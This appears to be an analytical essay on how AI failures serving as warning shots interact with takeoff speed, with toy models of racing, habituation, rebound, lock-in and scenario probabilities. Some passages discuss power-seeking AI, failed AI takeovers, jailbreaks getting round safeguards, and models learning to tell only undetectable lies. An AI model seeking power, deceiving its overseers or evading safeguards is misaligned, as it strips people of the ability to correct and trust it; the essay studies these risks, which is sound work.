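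Barkett and colleagues attribute this kind of drift to pressure to deliver, misplaced confidence from earlier successes, information that never reaches the people in charge, and oversight that loses its independence. They find all of these in AI development. Companies compete to release models, and each release that causes no disaster makes the next easier to approve. Safety researchers' concerns may not reach the executives who decide on a release. Companies also write and enforce many of their own safety rules, much as Boeing employees did a large part of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months.

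Habituation can greatly reduce the advantage of having many warnings. Suppose the first failure delays AI development by one month, and each later failure causes a delay 80 percent as long as the one before. Eight failures then delay development by about four months instead of eight, and the total delay can never exceed five months, however many failures occur. The failures still slow development in this case. Development speeds up only if safety standards fall below where they began, as they did when NASA's managers stopped requiring proof of safety.

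The authors seem to overstate their case when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that each failure has a 1 percent or a 10 percent chance of becoming a disaster. After ten independent failures that end harmlessly, that person should be about 72 percent confident that the chance is 1 percent. But it would be a mistake to extend this confidence to a more capable system, whose failures may be much more dangerous.

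Three well-known disasters can show how drift happens, but not how often it leads to disaster. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar patterns in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But they concede that their evidence about AI companies fits equally well with organisations learning under difficult conditions. AI companies employ substantial safety teams and discuss these risks more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

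They suggest distinguishing drift from learning by comparing successive versions of companies' safety policies. The rules would loosen when competitors advance if companies are drifting, and change when new safety evidence appears if they are learning. Nobody has yet done this systematically. The pauses of 2026 look more like learning, but a few months is too short to rule out drift.

As with earlier technologies, a run of similar failures may make voters and legislators more alarmed while the companies' engineers become less alarmed. Habituation matters most when the only people who can stop the work are those who have grown used to failures.

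### Rebound

Even a warning that leads to a pause may only delay progress and then speed it up, because a pause rarely stops everything. If companies stop improving their algorithms while chipmakers keep improving chips, the companies will have better hardware when they resume. People who study AI progress call this unused potential an overhang.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats capability as the sum of three quantities, each measured in powers of ten: investment, computing power per dollar, and software efficiency (capability per unit of computing power). Each quantity has a limit, and its overhang is how much it can still improve. Takeoff starts when capability reaches a fixed level. Developers then use up the remaining overhangs far more quickly, because AI systems do much of the research. Software improves fastest, since it doesn't require new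 factories or supercomputers.

Takeoff starts at a fixed level of combined progress, so if software contributes less, investment and hardware must contribute more. Suppose takeoff requires twelve steps of progress and software can improve by at most ten. If software, investment and hardware each contribute four steps, software has six left when takeoff begins. If a pause limits software to two steps, investment and hardware must contribute the other ten. Takeoff then begins later, but software has eight steps left and can improve further in a sudden burst.

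The model's published results come from tripling the rate at which companies use up the investment overhang before takeoff, rather than from simulating a pause directly. The author expects the effects to be similar. Tripling the rate raises the peak speed of takeoff from 25.5 to 28 powers of ten a year. In a second version of the model, a computer used to train an AI can afterwards run many copies of it as researchers. More investment means a larger computer and more copies, so the peak rises much more, from 24 to 52 powers of ten a year, or from a tenfold improvement every fifteen days to one every week.

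These speeds are illustrations, not forecasts. The author chose several parameters arbitrarily, spent 33 hours on the work, and warns that the model may overstate the effect of running more copies. Extra early investment makes no difference if investment would have reached its maximum before takeoff anyway. One reader objected that the investment overhang isn't fixed, because the world's supply of AI chips keeps growing. The model gives a reason to expect some rebound, but it can't show how large.

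*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case for using up overhangs early. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has argued that reaching AGI sooner makes a slow takeoff more likely because less spare computing power will have accumulated. Time during takeoff may also be more useful than time before it, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and regulators can see what they need to regulate. On this view, a pause now gains time before takeoff but loses some of the more useful time during it.

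A reader of that essay estimated that a pause would gain six months now and lose three later, guessing that algorithms contribute about as much to progress as hardware does. Such a pause is worthwhile unless a month during takeoff is worth more than two months before it. Another reader thought that, for alignment research, a month during takeoff was worth ten earlier months. The three lost months would then be worth thirty earlier ones, far more than the six gained. Neither estimate is based on measurements.

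The case against pausing is weaker when a warning shot comes during takeoff, because a pause then gives people more time with powerful systems. A pause that covered chips as well as software would also leave a smaller overhang. One reader thought chip production might be easier to slow than software because it depends on a fragile supply chain. If hardware efficiency doubles every two years, it improves by only about 4 percent in six weeks, so the pauses of 2026 were probably too short to create much of an overhang.

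### When each mechanism dominates

| Mechanism | Effect on later progress | Conditions under which it dominates |
|---|---|---|
| Racing | Cancels much of the slowdown, or speeds progress up if each side thinks itself the safer | Competitors are nearly level, the winner takes almost everything, and each expects the other to go ahead |
| Patching | Speeds progress up when fixes work only up to a point; if fixes never work, repeated alarms may slow it down | Fixes remove the visible fault but not its cause, and developers take them as proof that they can control future systems |
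| Habituation | Weakens the slowdown, or speeds progress up if safety standards fall | Many similar failures end harmlessly, and the people used to them are the only ones who can stop the work |
| Rebound | Delays takeoff, then makes it faster | A long pause covers only some inputs, the others keep accumulating, and developers resume at full speed |

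## What happens when both effects act at once?

When failures slow progress and slower progress brings more failures, a modest difference between two takeoffs can grow large, and a temporary slowdown might even become permanent. A small model shows what each outcome requires and how easily other forces can prevent it. The model is a new illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

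### How the gap widens

Suppose again that capability has to climb ten steps before the point of no return, and that people see two failures a year. If v is the speed in steps per year, the climb takes 10/v years. The number of failures, using the earlier formula with a constant rate, is

N = A/v

where A is 20 (ten steps times two failures a year). Let v0 be the baseline speed, and suppose that each failure lengthens the takeoff by 5 percent of its baseline length. If b stands for that 5 percent, the realised speed is

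v = v0 / (1 + bN)

The speed determines the number of failures and the failures determine the speed, so both equations have to hold together. Replacing N with A/v, and writing K for bA, gives

v = v0 / (1 + K/v) = v0·v / (v + K)

Unless v is zero, this simplifies to

v = v0 − K

In this example K is 1, so the response takes one step a year off the baseline speed. That is a small share of a fast takeoff's speed but a very large share of a slow one's.

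| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline speed, steps per year | 4 | 1.25 |
| Baseline length | 2.5 years | 8 years |
| Settled speed, steps per year | 3 | 0.25 |
| Length at the settled speed | 3.3 years | 40 years |
| Failures | about 7 | 80 |

The fast takeoff begins 3.2 times as fast as the slow one and ends up 12 times as fast because the loop amplifies the initial difference.

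The slow takeoff slows so much because failures add time, and more failures happen in that added time. Two failures happen each year, and each adds 5 percent of eight years, so a year of takeoff adds 0.8 of a year. The failures in that extra time add another 0.64 of a year, and so on, which stretches the takeoff from eight years to forty. In the fast takeoff, a year adds only a quarter of a year, and further additions soon become negligible.

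Slow takeoffs are also more sensitive to anything else that changes the baseline. If a fall in investment cuts the baseline speed by 10 percent, the settled speed drops by 13 percent in the fast takeoff and by half in the slow one. At a baseline of one step a year or less, every year of takeoff adds at least another year, and progress eventually stops.

The forty years shouldn't be taken literally. That figure holds only if people respond to the eightieth failure as strongly as to the first, and if the response has had time to settle. If people instead adjust their response once a year, based on the number of failures they would expect at the current speed, the fast takeoff slows from 4 to 3.2 after one adjustment and to about 3 after two. The slow takeoff goes from 1.25 to 0.69, then 0.51, then 0.42, and needs about ten adjustments to get close to 0.25. Most of the amplification therefore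 comes late, and only if people keep responding for years.

It also depends on failures building up with time. If they come with each new capability instead, the response slows both takeoffs by the same proportion. With ten failures in each, the speeds fall to 2.67 and 0.83, so the faster takeoff is still 3.2 times as fast as the slower one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) draws a similar distinction in an economic model of competing AI companies. In the model, part of the risk of catastrophe builds up with every month that a capable system is in use, and part with every gain in capability. Gan assumes, without measuring, that the two parts have equal weight.

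If both kinds of failure occur, the gap between the two takeoffs still widens because of failures that come with time, since those that come with capability slow both takeoffs equally. The many failures during the rapid progress of 2026 looked more like the kind that comes with capability, which is a reason to expect less amplification than the table suggests. But once progress slows, failures that come with time make up a larger share. *Preparing for a warning shot* likewise predicts that a stall or plateau would leave more opportunities for something to go visibly wrong.

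### How a slowdown could become permanent

People may put up with a few failures and then lose patience, whereas so far we have assumed that each failure has the same effect as the one before. The research on focusing events suggested that policy changes more often after several similar failures than after one. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes a pause that comes about this way, without any single decisive event. In its scenario, fraud, cybercrime, deepfakes and worries about children's safety make the public steadily more distrustful of AI, fear of losing jobs turns the distrust into a political issue, and politicians then restrict development.

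To represent this, let the response grow with the square of the number of failures:

v = v0 / (1 + bN²)

Replacing N with A/v as before gives

v = v0·v² / (v² + K²)

where K now stands for A√b. If A is still 20 and b is 1/400, K is again 1. A single failure then slows progress by only about a quarter of 1 percent, ten failures slow it by 20 percent, and forty slow it by 80 percent.

With a baseline speed of 2.5 steps a year, three speeds satisfy the equation. One is zero, and the other two are 2 and 0.5, the solutions of v² − 2.5v + 1 = 0. At a speed of 2, the takeoff lasts five years and has ten failures. At 0.5, it lasts twenty years and has forty failures. In both cases, there are just enough failures to hold the takeoff at that speed.

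The speeds of zero and 2 are stable, so progress returns to them after a small disturbance. The speed of 0.5 is a tipping point. Progress speeds up if it is slightly above 0.5, because there are too few failures to hold it back, and keeps slowing if it is slightly below, because there are so many. Suppose something unrelated to AI failures, such as a war that cuts off the supply of chips, reduces the speed from 2 to either 0.6 or 0.4. The chips then become available again, and people adjust their response once a year.

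| Years after the chips return | Speed if it had fallen to 0.6 | Speed if it had fallen to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 0.01 |

Progress recovers in the first case and dies out in the second, even though the original cause is gone in both. This is lock-in, where two takeoffs with the same technology, investment and public attitudes end up at different speeds because of what happened earlier.

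To have this effect, the slowdown must cut the speed by more than three quarters, from 2 to below 0.5, which is far more than the pauses of 2026 achieved. At a baseline speed of 4, the cut would have to be about 93 percent. At baselines below 2, the model has no stable speed above zero, so progress dies out without any outside shock. Lock-in is therefore mainly a possibility for takeoffs that are already fairly slow.

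A law or an institution could have a similar effect without an exact rule about squares. Genewein and colleagues cite work on how failures in complex systems can lead a technology to lose its social licence, the public's willingness to let it spread. Insurers might stop covering AI companies, or a new agency might require approval for every large training run. These arrangements could outlast the alarm that produced them. Lock-in can also protect fast progress. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) points out that market dominance, infrastructure and institutional routines can make a technology's course very hard to reverse, so the timing of regulation matters as well as its content.

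Competition can produce lock-in even if the public never reacts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a moderate risk of disaster can lead to either lasting restraint or lasting racing. One of their examples starts with a company slightly ahead of its rival, at the highest level of capability that is still safe. If the leader slows to a safe pace while the rival catches up, and the rival then slows down too, the leader's restraint becomes permanent. If the rival would keep racing whatever the leader did, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 from slowing down and 0.3448 from racing at once. That 1.5 percent difference is enough to stop a profit-maximising leader from slowing down.

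The restraint can also depend on a threat, with both companies holding back because each knows that the other would respond to any breach by racing forever. A single breach could then lock them into racing, even if both would prefer to return to the slower pace. This lock-in comes from what each company expects of the other and doesn't require a growing number of failures.

### Telling amplification from lock-in

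Amplification and lock-in can look alike at first, since both can leave a slow takeoff far behind a fast one. They differ most when the original cause of a slowdown disappears, because restoring the baseline speed eventually restores the settled speed under amplification but may not under lock-in. If investment falls and later recovers fully, but development stays at a fraction of its former pace for many years, that is evidence of lock-in.

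Comparing countries or companies could also help distinguish amplification from lock-in. If two countries have similar talent, money and chips but one has had a severe slowdown, their speeds should converge under amplification but could stay apart under lock-in. Across many countries, amplification should produce a continuous range of speeds, while lock-in should produce two clusters with few cases between them. A third piece of evidence is whether each failure provokes a stronger response than the last. In the model, lock-in requires a response that grows more than proportionally, though real institutions could be hard to reverse for other reasons.

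These comparisons would all be hard to make. The decades without American reactor orders after Three Mile Island could reflect lock-in, but orders had already collapsed for financial reasons and may have just stayed low. Biologists soon ended their pause on recombinant DNA, and OpenAI resumed training after its pauses of 2026. These recoveries don't rule out a tipping point, because both fields may have stayed far from one.

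Slow recovery does not establish lock-in either. In the table above, the speed that fell to 0.6 takes five years to reach 1.42 on its way back to 2. After two years, an observer might easily conclude that progress had stalled for good. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* adds that the effects of regulation are often delayed and indirect, so it may be hard to tell which rule, if any, is holding progress back.

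### When AI speeds up its own development

AI systems keep improving while people prepare a response to a warning shot. METR's time horizon has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, if a response takes twelve months to take effect, the time horizon would double three times and become eight times as long. A rule prompted by the failure of a system that can handle a week's work could then apply to systems that can handle two months' work.

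| Time for capability to double | Growth during a 1-month lag | Growth during a 12-month lag | Growth during a 24-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7 months | 1.10 times | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| 4 months | 1.19 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2 months | 1.41 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

How far AI advances before a rule takes effect depends on the lag divided by the doubling time. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four has the same effect as keeping it at seven and making the legislature take 75 percent longer. After an eightfold rise in time horizons, a rule designed for the system that failed may be out of date when it comes into force, though newer systems won't necessarily be eight times as dangerous.

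The doubling time may also shrink as AI systems take over more AI research. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Tom Davidson, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained that progress accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before. For example, an AI researcher that writes one paper a month might need three papers to find out how to run itself twice as efficiently. After three months, the same computers can run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two of them finish it in two months, and progress accelerates even though discoveries have become harder. If it takes eight papers, they need four months, and progress slows.

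Davidson reported that each doubling of efficiency in image-recognition software had taken slightly less than twice the effort of the last, which is close to the dividing line. He warned that the data were noisy and might not apply to more general systems. He also thought that AI able to do all AI research might make software progress ten times faster for a while, even if the acceleration later faded.

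This would leave far less time to respond. If the doubling time starts at four months and each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, capability grows almost thirtyfold during a twelve-month lag, compared with eightfold if the doubling time stays constant. All the doublings would finish within sixteen months, because 4 + 3 + 2.25 and so on never adds up to more than 16. Real progress would reach some limit first, but a response that took sixteen months would come too late to affect any of the acceleration.

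Acceleration also weakens the brake in the first model by raising the baseline speed. If AI doubles the slow takeoff's baseline from 1.25 to 2.5 steps a year, the settled speed rises from 0.25 to 1.5, a sixfold increase. Doubling the fast takeoff's baseline raises its settled speed only from 3 to 7. Better research tools therefore easily undo a slow takeoff that depends on people's responses to failures. As the takeoff speeds up, fewer of the extra failures that kept it slow occur.

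Gan models an accelerating takeoff that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with the first half of the rise in capability taking about 15 months and the second half only three. If failures that could serve as warnings built up evenly with time, five sixths of them would come in the first half, and people would have up to 15 months to respond to the earliest. But Gan puts three quarters of the danger in the last three months, when people would have hardly any time to develop a new response to a new kind of failure. The 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the division of the danger is Gan's own assumption.

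Institutions may not be able to speed up enough to compensate. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), the time people and institutions take to respond may not shorten as AI progress accelerates. Decision-makers under pressure may also hastily adopt restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. Such restrictions could shorten the lag but provoke opposition that soon leads governments to abandon them.

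Preparing the response before a failure is a more promising way to shorten the lag. Davidson recommended that AI companies watch for signs that AI is accelerating their own research, such as faster software progress or success on difficult research tasks, and have outside oversight and better security ready by the time these signs appear. If a prepared response took one month, capability would grow by only 19 percent in that time, assuming it doubles every four months.

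Even a prompt response may not last long enough. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers a company or country that wants to keep the risk of disaster below a fixed ceiling without losing its lead. A useful pause has to begin before the risk exceeds the ceiling, last long enough for safety research to make further development acceptable, and end before rivals catch up. In one scenario, even an immediate pause would have to last 35.5 months, but the lead allows only 12. A 12-month pause can keep the risk below the ceiling if the developer devotes spare computing power to safety once development resumes. So the time a warning shot gains may be much more useful if people also change what they do after the pause.

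### How fading alarm, patches and rebound change the result

The mechanisms described earlier that weaken or reverse the response have a larger effect in a loop, because less slowdown also means fewer failures later. The table adds each mechanism separately to the first model.

| What happens | Settled speed, fast takeoff | Settled speed, slow takeoff | Fast speed divided by slow speed |
|---|---|---|---|
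| Nobody responds | 4 | 1.25 | 3.2 |
| Every failure gets a full response | 3 | 0.25 | 12 |
| Each failure gets 80 percent of the previous response | 3.4 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Patches prevent half of the failures | 3.5 | 0.75 | 4.7 |
| A quarter of the lost speed returns | 3.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Failures speed progress up slightly | 4.4 | 1.65 | 2.7 |

Fading alarm removes almost all of the amplification. At the fading rate from the earlier habituation example, no number of failures can reduce the speed by more than 20 percent, so progress can't stop. The slow takeoff still has about twenty failures, but people barely react to most of them. Fading matters less when a takeoff has only a few failures and each gets a large response, because people have fewer chances to get used to them.

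Patches reduce the number of failures that can provoke a response. A textbook from the French AI safety centre CeSIA gives the example of jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Developers can often block a new jailbreak in the next version, and a slow takeoff would give them time to keep doing this. If patches prevent half of the failures in both takeoffs, the ratio between their speeds falls from 12 to 4.7. If only the slow takeoff leaves enough time for patches, the ratio falls to 4. In both cases the slow takeoff becomes faster, whether or not the patches have removed the underlying danger.

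Gan's model gives an example of rebound. If a company halves the share of its computing power devoted to research, the takeoff ends after 22.1 months instead of 18. The delay is small partly because research has diminishing returns, so half the computing power still produces about 71 percent of the progress. With a constant supply of computing power, Gan's formula would give 25.5 months, but the company keeps installing more chips, which shortens the delay by 3.4 months.

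Even a small rebound can undo lock-in. In the second model, if 5 percent of the speed lost to the response comes back, the stable speed near zero disappears and progress eventually returns to about 2 steps a year. Such a rebound might happen because some developers move to countries without restrictions. But the recovery is extremely slow at first. If people adjust their response once a year, progress that had stopped completely would take about nineteen years to regain half its former speed. For most of that time, the recovery would be hard to distinguish from a permanent halt.

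The last line of the table covers the case where failures make developers go faster, for instance because each side fears that the other's systems are less safe. The loop then narrows the gap, since the slow takeoff has more failures and so speeds up more. Failures might also speed up developers by showing what AI can do. An attack by AI agents frightens regulators, but it may also convince investors and generals that the technology is powerful.

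Davidson included something similar in a takeoff model that the blog Astral Codex Ten reviewed in 2023. In the model, impressive demonstrations produce a "wakeup", after which investment grows as fast as munitions spending does in wartime. The model treats the wakeup as a single moment for convenience, although the reviewer expected it to be gradual. The idea could be extended to accidents, which the review doesn't discuss as a cause. If they contributed to the wakeup, their effect on progress would depend on whether they increased investment more than caution.

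### What published models leave out

Researchers have modelled parts of this loop but seldom all of it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds few attempts to quantify how AI development and regulation change together. It adds that existing models concentrate on winner-take-all races and neglect the social setting, including users' expectations and regulators' attention.

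*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* (Sammy Martin and Daniel Eth, 2021) describes the takeoff module of the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project. The module's inputs are technical and include the kind of human-level AI that people build, when they build it, how much spare hardware exists then, and how hard it is to improve intelligence further. From these, the module estimates whether an intelligence explosion or a sudden jump will occur, how fast the economy will grow, and whether power will be spread across many AI systems or concentrated in a few.

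The module predicts an intelligence explosion if three conditions hold: improvements don't get harder too quickly, intelligence has no ceiling close to the human level, and progress depends mainly on intelligence rather than on slow physical processes. Otherwise, it estimates the new growth rate partly from the speed-ups that came with farming and industry. The calculation leaves out accidents, public opinion and regulation. In their closing comments, Martin and Eth acknowledge that slow politics and regulation might significantly lengthen doubling times or cause periods of stagnation, and say this part of the model needs more detail.

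MTAIR does include an effect in the other direction. *Modeling failure modes of high level machine intelligence* describes a later module in which faster progress leaves people less time to notice and correct misbehaviour. This is close to the warning link, although it concerns whether people correct failures, not how many they see. But the text describes no arrow from misbehaviour back to takeoff speed. The module also leaves out recovery from a temporary loss of control, so it excludes failed AI takeovers, which may be the most powerful warning shots of all.

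A diagram of this kind could include the response link by giving each year its own boxes for speed and failures. The number of boxes would grow quickly, and someone would have to estimate how strongly each failure affects the next year's progress. MTAIR's designers may have had good reason to leave the link out of a first version, but without it the model's takeoff speed is closer to a baseline speed than to a realised one.

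Gan's model has more room for human decisions, because companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on research. Three racing companies complete the takeoff in 18 months, while a common rule on research spending would stretch it to 69 months. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way. This suggests that a warning shot would slow the takeoff much more if it led to a rule for every company than if it led one company to pause. A response that doesn't limit the pace might barely change it. In the model, the White House accord of September 2026 improves safety checks but doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from going faster.

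But Gan's companies choose a fixed share of computing power and keep to it for the whole takeoff, so a frightening failure partway through can't change what they do next. The only event that interrupts progress is a catastrophe that destroys all the companies' prospects, and the model contains no smaller failures to learn from.

Of these models, the one in *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) treats learning most fully. The paper examines how a regulator should control a technology that might turn out to be good or bad. Society can learn which by building or using more of the technology, and also by waiting while current systems reveal their effects. Building more brings information sooner, but it can't be reversed if the technology turns out to be bad. Waiting is safer but delays any benefits. The company developing the technology knows at least as much as the regulator,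 but it is too willing to take risks, either because other people bear much of the harm or because it gets an outsized share of the gains.

Suppose that a technology has an 80 percent chance of being good. A good technology benefits society by 10 a year and a bad one harms it by 25 a year. Deploying it immediately is worth 3 a year on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 25), or 6 over two years. If society waits a year and learns for certain which kind it is, it can deploy only a good technology and gain 8 on average in the second year, so waiting is better. But if the company gets the full benefit and suffers only a fifth of the harm, immediate deployment is worth 14 to it over two years, while waiting is still worth only 8, so it deploys at once unless somebody stops it.

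Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which is a cap on how far the technology may advance by each date. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would advance the technology if it were in charge, and revises the cap as new information arrives. Below the cap, the company chooses its own pace and pays no tax or penalty.

Their main result is that no rule guarantees society a better outcome than the cap when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or exactly how much risk it is willing to take. In the worst case, the company has no extra information, so no rule can do better than the regulator's own best plan. Under the cap, society never does worse than that on average. A company that is more willing to take risks than society will stay below the cap only if it has a good reason to be careful, and its caution then benefits society too.

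They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. Some other rules give the same guarantee but pay the company to move closer to the cap. The regulator could do better by cancelling those payments once development was under way, so the company would have little reason to count on the payments. This matters for warning shots because a promise to slow down after a failure is not very credible if the government will want to break it when the failure comes.

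The two ways of learning correspond roughly to failures that appear as AI systems become more capable and failures that appear as time passes. The model also allows for combinations, such as a side effect that appears only after a powerful system has been in use for a while. New evidence can also change how people interpret old evidence. Odd behavior in an early AI system might look harmless until a later system does something dangerous in the same way.

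Unlike the loop model, *Technology Speed Limits* lets the regulator respond to good news as well as bad. If people learn during a pause that a technology is safe, the regulator can raise the cap, so the pause need not become permanent. The results still hold when waiting makes the technology safer, including when harms are harder to fix at a larger scale. But the regulator in this model oversees a single company and can enforce a new cap immediately. With a twelve-month enforcement lag, several competing companies or a rival country outside the regulator's control, the best speed limit might have to be stricter from the start, because the regulator could not count on tightening it in time.

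## How should scenario probabilities allow for this dependence?

Forecasters should estimate the chances of warning shots and of an effective response separately for each takeoff speed. Multiplying the overall probability of a fast takeoff by the overall probability of warning shots makes fast takeoffs with warnings look far too likely. Their estimate of the total risk of catastrophe may still be almost right, but they will misjudge which scenarios contribute most of that risk.

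### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives a slow takeoff a 60 percent chance and a fast one 40 percent, where "slow" and "fast" refer to baseline speed. She puts the chance of at least one warning shot at 80 percent if takeoff is slow and 20 percent if it is fast. The overall chance of at least one warning shot is then 56 percent (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2).

| Scenario | Correct probability | Probability if speed and warnings were independent |
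|---|---|---|
| Slow, with warnings | 48% | 34% |
| Slow, without warnings | 12% | 26% |
| Fast, with warnings | 8% | 22% |
| Fast, without warnings | 32% | 18% |

The last column multiplies the chance of each speed by the overall chance of warnings. For a fast takeoff with warnings, this gives 0.4 × 0.56, or 22 percent, almost three times the correct figure. Multiplying this way also nearly halves the probability of the worst case, a fast takeoff without warnings.

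A warning helps only if it leads to a brake, meaning a response that takes effect before the point of no return and slows development enough to lower the risk. Suppose warnings lead to a brake in half of the slow takeoffs that have them, but in only a tenth of the fast takeoffs that do. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe without a brake is 30 percent in a slow takeoff and 50 percent in a fast one, and that a brake lowers these to 5 percent and 10 percent respectively. For simplicity, suppose nobody brakes without a warning shot, although biologists did so before Asilomar.

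| Scenario | Probability | Chance of catastrophe | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, with a brake | 24% | 5% | 1.2% |
| Slow, without a brake | 36% | 30% | 10.8% |
| Fast, with a brake | 0.8% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Fast, without a brake | 39.2% | 50% | 19.6% |
| Total | 100% | | 31.7% |

If nobody ever braked, the total probability of catastrophe would be 38 percent, and fast takeoffs would account for 53 percent of it. Counting the brake lowers the total to about 32 percent but raises the fast-takeoff share to 62 percent, because almost all of the prevented catastrophes would have happened in slow takeoffs.

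A forecaster who used only overall averages would miss this shift. In the example, a brake follows 44 percent of all takeoffs with warnings. If she applied the 56 percent and the 44 percent to both speeds, her total would be 30 percent, which is close to the correct answer. But she would put the fast share at 53 percent, as if the brake didn't exist, and might spend too little on preparing for a fast takeoff.

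The brake also makes the risk depend more on takeoff speed. Without it, the risk is 50 percent in a fast takeoff and 30 percent in a slow one, a gap of 20 percentage points. With it, the risks are 49 percent and 20 percent, a gap of 29 points. Evidence that takeoff will be faster than expected should therefore worry people more if they think warnings usually lead to a response.

### Which estimates matter most

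Let s be the chance of a brake after warnings in a slow takeoff, and f the same chance in a fast one. With the other numbers held fixed, the total risk in percent is

38 − 12s − 3.2f

The 12 is the probability of a slow takeoff with warnings (0.48) times the 25 points by which a brake reduces the risk in that case. The 3.2 is the probability of a fast takeoff with warnings (0.08) times a reduction of 40 points. A brake reduces the risk more in a fast takeoff, but a fast takeoff with warnings is so much less likely that s matters almost four times as much as f.

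| Change to the example | Total risk | Fast share of it |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 31.7% | 62% |
| Brake after 10% of slow takeoffs with warnings, not 50% | 36.5% | 54% |
| Brake after 90% of them | 26.9% | 73% |
| Brake after 50% of fast takeoffs with warnings, not 10% | 30.4% | 61% |
| Warnings in 80% of fast takeoffs, not 20% | 30.7% | 61% |
| Both of the previous two changes | 25.6% | 53% |
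| Warnings lead to racing in slow takeoffs where they had led to a brake | 40.1% | 49% |
| Slow takeoff 40% likely, not 60% | 37.5% | 79% |

In a fast takeoff, more warnings alone or a better response alone reduces the total by only about one point. Together they reduce it by six, because each is of little use without the other. If failures come with each new capability, as they seemed to in 2026, a fast takeoff might have plenty of warnings. Preparing a response that takes weeks instead of years could then help much more than if warnings were rare.

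In the racing row, competition is assumed to raise the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 40 percent in the slow takeoffs where people would otherwise have braked. Under that assumption, warnings make the future more dangerous than it would be if nobody responded to them, so a forecaster who thinks racing is possible shouldn't treat "no brake" as the worst response.

### Why people would keep going for years

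A fast catastrophe may need only one bad decision, such as a company deploying a system it can't control, because nobody has time to correct the mistake. A slow catastrophe takes years, so anyone who predicts one has to explain why people keep deploying dangerous systems as failures accumulate. Sammy Martin observes that slow scenarios replace the technical assumption that AI improves too fast for anyone to respond with the social assumption that people have time to respond but do it badly.

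The clearer the warning signs in a slow scenario, the stronger the reasons people would need for not stopping. In one slow scenario, people hand more and more decisions to useful AI systems until they have lost control, with few obvious disasters along the way. Ordinary commercial incentives could be enough to keep this going. In another, networks of AI-run businesses use up resources that people need over several years, and there are clear signs that humans are losing control. That scenario is believable only if the incentives to continue are very strong, for instance because many people share in the profits and the industry has captured its regulators.

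The requirement is demanding because people have to persist year after year. If each year of a slow takeoff has a 13 percent chance of a brake, the chance of a brake at some point is about 50 percent over five years and 75 percent over ten. These figures assume that the years are independent, which is unlikely because whatever prevents a response in the first year will often still be there in the second. If there is a 50 percent chance that political conditions rule out a brake completely, the chance of a brake can't exceed 50 percent, however long the takeoff lasts.

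Martin's comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change suggest very different values for s. He thinks the nuclear comparison holds only if harm comes quickly, a small version of the disaster has already happened, and people are sure beforehand that deployment would be catastrophic. A warning shot could be the small version, but it is less likely to make people sure, because people who survive one failure can still doubt that the next would be worse.

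Martin adds that the response may depend on how well people understand the failures and on public anger about other effects of AI, such as unemployment. If the nuclear comparison implies a 90 percent chance of a brake after warnings in a slow takeoff and the climate comparison implies 10 percent, the total risk in the example is 27 percent using the nuclear comparison and 37 percent using the climate one. Two people who agree on every technical question could therefore differ by ten percentage points because they have different precedents in mind.

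### Correction as a step in a longer argument

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before. The steps concern AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power would help them achieve their aims. Carlsmith's estimates for the six steps multiply to about 5 percent, though by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

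He uses "correction" to mean people noticing that an AI system is seeking power and stopping it. Correction isn't one of his six steps, but it affects two of them. The fourth step is that such systems seek power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. He expects a good number of warning shots before failures that large, so this step can happen only if people haven't responded to them adequately. The fifth step is that the problem grows until humanity permanently loses power, which requires correction to fail again after the damage.

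Carlsmith thinks serious failures could trigger product recalls, new laws, international agreements and, in extreme cases, worldwide bans. He points out that countries have held back from human cloning. But he doesn't think warnings are enough. Penalising a system for lying, for example, may teach it to tell only the lies nobody will detect. Like Martin, he compares AI with climate change, though he grants that AI failures might be more immediate and easier to trace to their cause.

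In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, to estimate the probabilities of the same steps. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023) compares their answers with his.

| Step, given the ones before it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
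| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones | 40% | 58% |
| Unsafe systems cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

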